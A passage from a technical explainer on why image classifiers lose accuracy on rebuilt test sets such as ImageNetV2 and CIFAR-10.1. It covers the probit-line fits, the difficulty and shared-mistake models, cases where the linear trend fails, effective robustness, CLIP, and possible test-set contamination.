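| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.3 |
| Fisher vectors, middle | 28.3 | 19.2 | 11.2 | 19.9 |
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 14.5 |

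The probit line and the percentage line are almost indistinguishable for the better networks. They differ for the Fisher vector models, where the probit line comes within about a point of each model's score and the percentage line misses by 5 to 12 points.

### Difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues propose a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier has a skill $s$, both single numbers. The classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. That probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 84% for an image one unit easier, and 16% for an image one unit harder.

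Suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier's accuracy then follows in three steps:

1. Getting an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the same as drawing a standard normal number $Z$ and succeeding when $Z \le s - \tau$, or $Z + \tau \le s$.
2. The sum $Z + \tau$ of two independent normal quantities is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$.
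3. The accuracy is the chance that this sum is at most $s$:

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore just $(s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$, which is a linear function of skill. Two test sets give two such functions of the same $s$. Solving the old one for $s$ and substituting into the new one gives the straight line above, with

$$u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}$$

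The slope depends only on how widely difficulty varies in each set. The offset is negative when the new images are harder on average.

If image difficulty has a spread of 1 in both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.4 on average, then $u = 1$ and $v = -0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.283$.

| Old accuracy | Old probit | New probit | New accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.253 | −0.030 | 48.8% | 11.2 |
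| 80% | 0.842 | 0.559 | 71.2% | 8.8 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.999 | 84.1% | 5.9 |

There is no overfitting here, and every classifier faces the same change in the images, yet the better classifiers lose fewer points. In percentages, the slope is 1.12 between the first two rows and 1.29 between the last two. Losses also shrink as accuracy falls below about 56%, because a classifier then has less accuracy to lose. The Fisher vector models fit this pattern, losing 11.0, 9.1 and 6.2 points from the largest model to the smallest.

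Recht and colleagues warn that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". They chose the normal curve because it makes the algebra easy, and other S-shaped curves would be as plausible. The model also makes the strong assumption that every picture has a place on a single scale of difficulty. That scale does not apply to people, who did almost equally well on both test sets and missed different pictures from the ones the networks missed, so it can only describe difficulty for classifiers of the kind tested.

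*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) tries to measure the difficulty of each test image with a "confusion score", based on the probabilities that a trained model assigns to the classes. Test sets that differed from the training data had higher average scores, and the shift towards confusing images was a major source of the lost accuracy. Because the score comes from a model, it supports the idea that these test sets contain more images that are hard for networks, but doesn't explain what makes those images hard.

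### What is left of the slope argument

Harder images alone produce a slope above 1, so a fair test for overfitting that grew over the years compares the measured slope with the slope expected from harder images, not with 1.

CIFAR-10's slope is 1.69 in percentages, compared with 1.11 for ImageNet. On the probit scale, a line from the best CIFAR-10 network (98.4% old, 95.5% new) to the best random-features model (85.6% old, 73.1% new) has a slope of almost exactly 1. Because the CIFAR-10 models score so close to 100%, a constant increase in difficulty would account for nearly all of the steepness in percentages, so the 1.69 is weaker evidence than it looked.

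For ImageNet, the probit slope between AlexNet and PNASNet is 0.94, slightly below 1. If the new images were harder by the same amount for both networks and no more varied, AlexNet's loss would imply 73.7% for PNASNet on ImageNetV2, and it scored 72.2%. There are at least three ways to explain the missing 1.5 points:

- Tuning could have raised PNASNet's old score by about 1.2 points more than AlexNet's.
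- The new images could vary slightly more in difficulty, with a spread of 1.12 against 1 in the old set.
- Part of it could be chance, since each new score has a margin of about a point. With VGG-11 in place of AlexNet, the slope is 0.97.

A large overfitting effect would be hard to miss. If tuning had added five points to PNASNet's old score and nothing to AlexNet's, the same reasoning would put PNASNet at 67.5% on the new images, nearly five points below its actual score. More overfitting could go undetected if the new images varied less in difficulty than the old ones. If the spread in difficulty were 0.8 for the new images and 1 for the old, the two scores would be compatible with about three points of extra inflation for PNASNet. The slope is therefore still evidence against a big build-up of overfitting over the years, but it can't exclude a few points.

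Harder images would also explain why Engstrom and colleagues' correction for noisy crowd ratings lowered both the average accuracy loss and the slope. If the extra difficulty causes both, removing most of it should reduce both.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The difficulty model assumes a particular curve and distribution. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) look for an explanation that doesn't require these assumptions. They start from the earlier finding that classifiers make many of the same mistakes.

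The similarity of two models can be measured by their dominance probability, the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger gets wrong. If it is zero, the stronger model gets right every image that the weaker one does, and some others. If two models with 75.6% accuracy made errors independently, their dominance probability would be about 18%. Among 66 of the ImageNet models, every pair was below 9%, and 76% of pairs were below 5%.

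Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. The middle model then gets 10% more of the images right than the weakest, and the best model gets another 10% right. On a new test set, these two groups of images can make up a larger or smaller share. If both shares change by the same factor, the three models stay on a line. If the first share falls to 8% and the second rises to 12%, the middle model ends up 2 points below the line through the other two.

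Images that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, don't affect whether the scores lie on one line. If the new test set has many more images that all three get wrong, every score drops by the same amount and the line stays straight. Accuracy can therefore drop a lot while the scores still lie close to a line.

Mania and Sra then need a limit on how unevenly the groups can change. For every three models, they look at the six patterns of right and wrong answers in which the models do not all do equally well. If a pattern covers a share $p$ of the old images, its share $q$ of the new ones must satisfy

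$$(1-\delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

The $\delta$ values limit the proportional change, and the $\nu$ values allow for small absolute changes. The 66 models give 274,560 such patterns. All of them stay within the limits if a pattern may shrink by up to 31% or grow by up to 38%, plus a further 0.5 percentage points downwards or 0.8 upwards. For 95% of them, much tighter limits are enough, with no proportional decrease and a proportional increase of at most 25%.

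Neither condition is sufficient alone, as two of their examples show:

| | Old accuracies | New accuracies | Distance of the middle model from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models, but a large change in the images | 60, 70, 80 | 50, 90, 90 | 20 points |
| Independent models, with a change as small as ImageNetV2's | 60, 70, 80 | 64.6, 57.3, 82.6 | 16.3 points |

If the three models are perfectly ordered and the change is as small as the one on ImageNetV2, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Moving the line halfway towards the middle model halves that distance. Allowing a dominance probability of up to 5%, which is more realistic, raises the limit to 8.4 points.

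The scores lie closer to a line than these limits require, so the theory explains why they must be roughly in line but not why they fit so closely. The worst-fitting model was 4.4 points from the straight line in percentages and only 1 point from the probit line. Mania and Sra suspect that the close probit fit may be partly a coincidence. A line in percentages with one bend fits almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 against 0.998. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that a fitted line accounts for.) But the bent line has more numbers to adjust, so its good fit is less impressive.

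The theory is weaker for CIFAR-10. Some patterns became up to 2.7 times as common on the new images, not counting the small absolute allowance, so the guarantee is poor. Mania and Sra point out that only rare patterns, those covering at most 3% of the old images, need a limit this high.

They also leave open why models are so similar. It could be the shared training data, the shared designs, or something else. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 703 pairs of language models and found that they tended to fail on the same items more than chance would predict. It also used text compression to compare the models' writing. A measure of shared failure was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for the pairs whose writing was most alike. This suggests that how models are made affects how much their failures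 overlap, but it provides little direct evidence about image classifiers.

### How widely the line holds

Older theory gave no reason to expect a line. It only limits the gap between a model's accuracy on old and new data, based on how much the two populations differ. If that limit were 12 points, a model that scored 75% on the old data could score anywhere from 63% to 87% on the new data, so two such models could differ by up to 24 points.

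*Accuracy on the Line* tested how general the pattern is, with more than 3,000 trained models. These are some of the probit fits:

| Old data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The old test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
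| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | Satellite photographs, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The line therefore also appears outside rebuilt test sets. It held for methods as different as nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers also varied the models' settings, stopped training early, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of the data. All of the resulting models fell on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. This is evidence against a kind of overfitting that the slope can't detect, in which every published model's score is inflated by the same amount. Models trained briefly or on little data were not selected for their test scores, so if selection had inflated the scores of the well-tuned models by several points, these weaker models should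 lie above the line through the well-tuned ones. The check isn't conclusive, because the weaker models use designs that earlier researchers had tuned.

The study also gives a second theoretical model, which starts from the data instead of from difficulty. Two classes of points form round clouds in a space with many dimensions $d$, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's width. Now let the new data multiply the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the width by $\gamma$, and push the centres in a random direction as well. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any boundary fixed beforehand, so the push hardly matters, and

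$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

This formula has a slope but no offset, whereas on ImageNetV2 the slope is near 1 and the offset accounts for most of the drop. If $\alpha/\gamma$ were 0.7, a classifier with 60% accuracy would fall to 57% and one with 90% to 82%, so the better one would lose more. The difficulty model describes ImageNetV2 better, although a theory of two classes may not carry over to 1,000.

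The researchers could, however, test a prediction of the cloud model. The scores should lie on a line if the new data keep the shape of the clouds, but not if the shape changes. When the researchers added random noise that was equally strong in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where old and new accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer also lie on a line, with the same slope and offset. Counting agreements needs no labels, so one can estimate the line from unlabelled new images and use it to predict a network's new accuracy from its old one.

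### Where the line fails

In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the task is to tell whether a patch contains a tumour, and the new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital, so their old scores were almost no help in predicting their new ones.

The relation can even turn negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, with different random starts and for one to ten rounds. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or data like and unlike the training data.) Within nearly every network, more rounds brought higher accuracy on the hospitals in the training data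 and lower accuracy on a new hospital. The trade-off was clearer among 24,000 more classifiers trained with a penalty that made them rely on different features. Inverse relations also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models they chose. When they kept only classifiers trained for the full ten rounds and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends vanished and a vertical streak remained. Researchers who discard every model without an excellent old score see only a thin slice of the graph.

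A higher old score can go with a lower new score when a clue works in one dataset and misleads in the other. If cows stand on grass in the old pictures and on sand in the new ones, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows does better on the old set and worse on the new one. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a clue can lower the old error and raise the new one. In the difficulty model, this means that the order of images from easy to hard has changed, so skill on one set becomes a handicap on the other. They also cite cases from other work, including a subset of CIFAR images on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy do worse.

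Later work found more ways to break the line:

- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that scores on different subgroups of one dataset form a moon-shaped curve when misleading clues are present. The agreement between networks then bends too, but lies above the accuracies, so it no longer predicts them.
- Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation.
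- *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tables encoded as text embeddings, warns that predictions of performance on shifted data can be spurious. It also plots scores that give every class equal weight, because plain accuracy can hide changes in how common the classes are. ImageNetV2 avoids that last problem by having ten images in every class.
- *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy on new data and found that they failed where subgroups had strong misleading clues. On subgroups without such clues, the predictions ranked the results reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

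Teney and colleagues order these patterns informally by how much the data changes. ImageNetV2 is their example of the mildest change, where models that score higher on the old test set reliably score higher on the new one. The argument about biased choices of models also applies to ImageNet, since most of its published classifiers were selected for doing well on the original validation set. Classifiers deliberately trained to rely on different features might scatter more widely on ImageNetV2 than the 219 in the table above.

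## Have later models closed the gap?

By 2021, later models had narrowed the gap but not closed it. A Google network trained on 300 million extra images still lost about 8 points on ImageNetV2, and OpenAI's CLIP lost about 6, compared with nearly 11 for PNASNet, the top scorer on the old images in the 2019 study. That study found a linear trend between accuracy on the old and new images, which predicts most of the Google network's improvement. CLIP did much better than the trend predicts, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it more robust.

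### Effective robustness

Old scores predict new ones so well that a model can do better on ImageNetV2 just by being better on the old images. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract what the line predicts. A model's **effective robustness** is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ gives the new accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models reach at a given old accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original validation set and 72% on ImageNetV2. The 2019 line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

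Effective robustness can rank models differently from their accuracy on the new images. In an example from the paper, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but the 2019 line predicts 79.7% for it, so its effective robustness is −3.7 points. The first model's is +6.4 points.

A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. If a network that scores 80% on the original test set and 68.6% on the new one, which puts it on the line, is made to answer at random on half the images, its scores fall to about 40% and 34%. The probit line from the previous section, which is more reliable at low accuracy, predicts 29% on the new images, so the damaged network has an effective robustness of about 5 points. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report **relative robustness**, the change in accuracy on the new images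 that a modification causes. Here it is about −34 points. A useful modification has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

### Two hundred models before CLIP

Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to 78 standard models trained only on the ImageNet training set. They used the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $x$ with $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and, much like the probit scale, stretches differences between accuracies near 0 or 1. The line fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($R^2$ rounds to 1.00).

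They then looked for models above the line. Their collection included 86 networks that researchers had tried to make more robust, for example by training them on deliberately misleading images or on distorted copies of photographs. These methods brought little or no gain on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with resistance to artificial noise, blur and weather effects, and −0.05 with resistance to deliberately misleading images.

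The main exceptions among the more accurate models had learned from far more data:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt, several versions | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million pictures from a Google collection | +1.1 |
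| ResNet-101 | The same Google collection | −0.23 |

The last two networks used the same extra pictures, so the number of pictures alone does not explain the gains. The gains are also small. The Noisy Student network's accuracy dropped 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 points expected from the line.

To isolate the effect of training set size, the researchers trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They caution that all these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data might help only once accuracy on the original test set is near its ceiling.

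### CLIP

CLIP broke this pattern a year later. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP learns to give a picture and its own text similar internal representations and mismatched pairs different ones, whereas standard networks learn to choose among 1,000 fixed classes.

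CLIP can then classify ImageNet pictures without having trained on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class, someone writes a phrase such as "a photo of a strawberry", and the model picks the class whose phrase best matches the picture. Researchers can also use ImageNet's labelled training images to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on CLIP's unchanged image representations.

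The table compares CLIP with Noisy Student and two networks from the 2019 study. The last two columns show how far each model lies above or below the 2019 percentage line and the probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet.

| Model | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Gap | Against percentage line | Against probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | +0.4 | (used for the line) |
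| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 6.1 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 85.4 | 75.9 | 9.5 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 8.1 | +2.4 | +1.0 |

Zero-shot CLIP and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on the old images, but CLIP is 6.8 points better on the new ones. No model in the earlier collection had nearly as large an advantage on ImageNetV2 over a model with similar accuracy on the old images. CLIP's accuracy also falls by less than the roughly 8 points that standard networks are estimated to lose because of noisy crowd ratings alone. Either the less clear photographs are not as hard for CLIP, or its score on the old images understates its skill.

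Most of the advantage disappears when CLIP is trained on ImageNet. The linear probe gained 9.2 points on the old images and 5.8 on the new ones, so the gap widened. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet also reduced their robustness across five test sets that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, though they stayed clearly ahead of networks trained only on ImageNet.

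Models trained on ImageNet presumably learn habits that improve accuracy more on the original validation set than on ImageNetV2, such as guessing which of several objects in a crowded picture ImageNet would have recorded as the label. Zero-shot CLIP has had less chance to learn these habits.

Noisy Student has the best new score in the table. It beats zero-shot CLIP by ten points on ImageNetV2 despite its larger gap, so it is the better choice for classifying photographs like these. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested a wider range of CLIP models and found that they had higher effective robustness than standard networks on all the natural test sets, and higher relative robustness on all but ImageNetV2. The paper's explanation is that ImageNetV2 follows ImageNet's own procedure, so standard networks already do well on it.

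### Is the training data the cause?

CLIP differs from a standard network in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* describes experiments on five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, learning from text, using written phrases at test time, and the method of matching images with text.

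To test the effect of text, the team needed images with both class labels and captions. They took the web addresses in an older ImageNet release, kept those that pointed to Flickr, and retrieved each photo's title, description and tags. After removing duplicates and profanity, they had the original text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. They named this set ImageNet-Captions.

They trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures twice, once with captions, using CLIP's method, and once with class labels. Both versions fell on roughly the same line. With the fullest captions, the CLIP version scored 31.5% on the old images and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. This gap of 7.5 points looks small only because the model's accuracy is low. Starting from the language half of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

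The next experiment removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million Flickr pictures with English text. CLIP does gain robustness when trained on this dataset. The team first trained a network on the pictures alone, then gave it class labels by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, which produced labels for 11.4% of the pictures. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on the original validation set, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

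The other candidates had little effect. In more than a hundred trials with different phrases, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as also happens when a network answers some questions at random. Networks trained on ImageNet with matching methods like CLIP's stayed close to the line. For training set size, the team relied on the earlier finding that shrinking the set does not change effective robustness.

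The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures, which the team describes as a more diverse training distribution. The case against language as the cause is strong because the comparison held the pictures fixed. The account of what the pictures contribute is weaker, because "diverse" does not specify which property matters. The networks trained on ImageNet-Captions were also far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP, whose 400 million training pictures are not public.

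### The choice of old score

If training data makes the difference, the original ImageNet validation set may be the wrong reference for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) by comparing 36 networks trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. They also built a second reference test from YFCC images held out of training, which they labelled automatically from the captions.

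- Measured against the original ImageNet validation set, the YFCC models seemed more robust on ImageNetV2.
- Measured against the YFCC test, the ImageNet models seemed more robust on ImageNetV2.

Each group does relatively badly on a reference test unlike its own training data. That lowers the prediction for ImageNetV2, and the model then beats it. Shi and colleagues therefore predict the new accuracy from both reference scores, $x$ and $y$:

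$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}\,x + w_y\,\text{logit}\,y + b$$

Predicting ImageNetV2 accuracy from two scores gives a plane instead of a line. As an invented example in plain percentages, let the prediction be $0.8x + 0.2y - 7$, where $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is accuracy on the web pictures. An ImageNet model with 76% on ImageNet and 40% on the web pictures should get 61.8% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with 76% and 70% should get 67.8%. If the CLIP model scores 68%, it looks 6.2 points more robust than the ImageNet model when only ImageNet accuracy is considered, but it is just 0.2 points above the prediction from both scores.

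The actual results on ImageNetV2 follow the same pattern. LAION is a public collection of pictures and text from the web. OpenCLIP is a set of freely available CLIP models, and SLIP adds image-only training to CLIP's method.

| Models | One reference test | Two reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC, 13 models | +1.69 | −0.16 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, 14 models | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on YFCC | +3.95 | −0.33 |
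| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | +4.70 | +0.38 |
| SLIP, trained on YFCC | +5.25 | −0.12 |

The fit included the first two groups, which partly explains why they lie close to the plane. The last three groups are better evidence because they were not used in the fit. For all five, the apparent robustness on ImageNetV2 nearly disappears.

CLIP models do score higher on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet-trained networks with the same score on the original test set. The result shows that one can predict this advantage from how well they do on web pictures in general, without assuming any special resistance to a change of test set.

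The method is weaker on ImageNetV2 because Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference tests are closer to each other than to the new test, as ordinary photographs are closer to each other than to sketches. ImageNetV2 is a near copy of the ImageNet validation set, and surely resembles it more than the second reference, a sample of captioned web pictures, does. That second reference may then measure a broader skill that also helps on ImageNetV2, and subtracting it would hide a real strength. The method also requires knowing what each model trained on, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to the original CLIP.

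### Newer and more accurate networks

The old pattern held up well for models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The probit line predicts the accuracy of both Noisy Student and the CLIP linear probe on the new images to within about a point, although both are more accurate on the old images than any network in the 2019 study. The percentage line is off by 2.4 points for Noisy Student because it overstates the loss at high accuracies.

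Accuracy on the original validation set has risen further since 2021. EVA-02, whose suggestions the Ghent team used to relabel ImageNetV2, has a published top-1 accuracy of 90.0% on that set. For a network at that level, the probit line predicts 81.6% on ImageNetV2 and the percentage line predicts 79.7%, a drop of roughly 8 to 10 points. These projections are based on networks from 2018 or earlier, and only measured scores on both test sets can confirm them.

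Image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a representation for other programs to use, have also improved. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear classifier that uses its largest network's representations, compared with 98.4% for the best network in the 2019 study. But a higher score on an old test set does not show how much of the gap remains on a rebuilt one. An encoder that scores 90% on the original ImageNet validation set would need well over 81.6% on ImageNetV2 to count as more robust than its predecessors, and about 90% to close the gap.

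### Could the new photographs be in the training data?

Contamination, meaning test images in the training data, could make later models look better on ImageNetV2 than they are. The 2019 results are largely free of this problem, because those networks learned from the ImageNet training set and Recht and colleagues had removed near copies of its images from ImageNetV2. Models trained on web pictures may have seen the test images, which were posted on public Flickr pages between 2012 and 2014 and have been free to download as a test set since 2019.

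Recht and colleagues found candidate images by searching Flickr for class names, so the text beside a photograph probably contains the name of its class. In ImageNet-Captions, 94% of the photographs had the class name somewhere in their Flickr text. A model trained on such a page would have seen a test image with something close to its label.

The original validation images have the same problem, though, since many of them also came from Flickr. If a model has memorised an equal share $c$ of both test sets, and its true accuracies are $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$, the gap becomes

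$$(1-c)\,(a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}})$$

If a model memorised a tenth of each test set, a 12-point gap would shrink only to 10.8 points. To halve the gap, it would have to memorise half of each set.

Memorising only the new set would close more of the gap. The 2019 line predicts 64.4% for zero-shot CLIP, which scored 70.1%. Memorisation could explain the difference only if the model had memorised about 16% of ImageNetV2, or 1,600 photographs, and none of the old images, which is hard to believe. Noisy Student's one-point advantage over the probit line would require memorising only about 5% of the new set, so contamination could more easily account for gains of that size.

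Direct measurements are harder to interpret. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for overlap with CLIP's training data and, according to Shi and colleagues, considered direct overlap unlikely. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot verify that analysis because OpenAI has not released the training images.

The models trained on YFCC and LAION provide some indirect evidence about memorisation. If they had memorised many ImageNetV2 photographs, their ImageNetV2 scores should be higher than their results on the two reference tests predict. The OpenCLIP models, which were not used to fit the plane, were within 0.4 points of it on average. However, the models used to fit the plane were trained on the same two collections, so the plane could already include some of the effect of memorised images.
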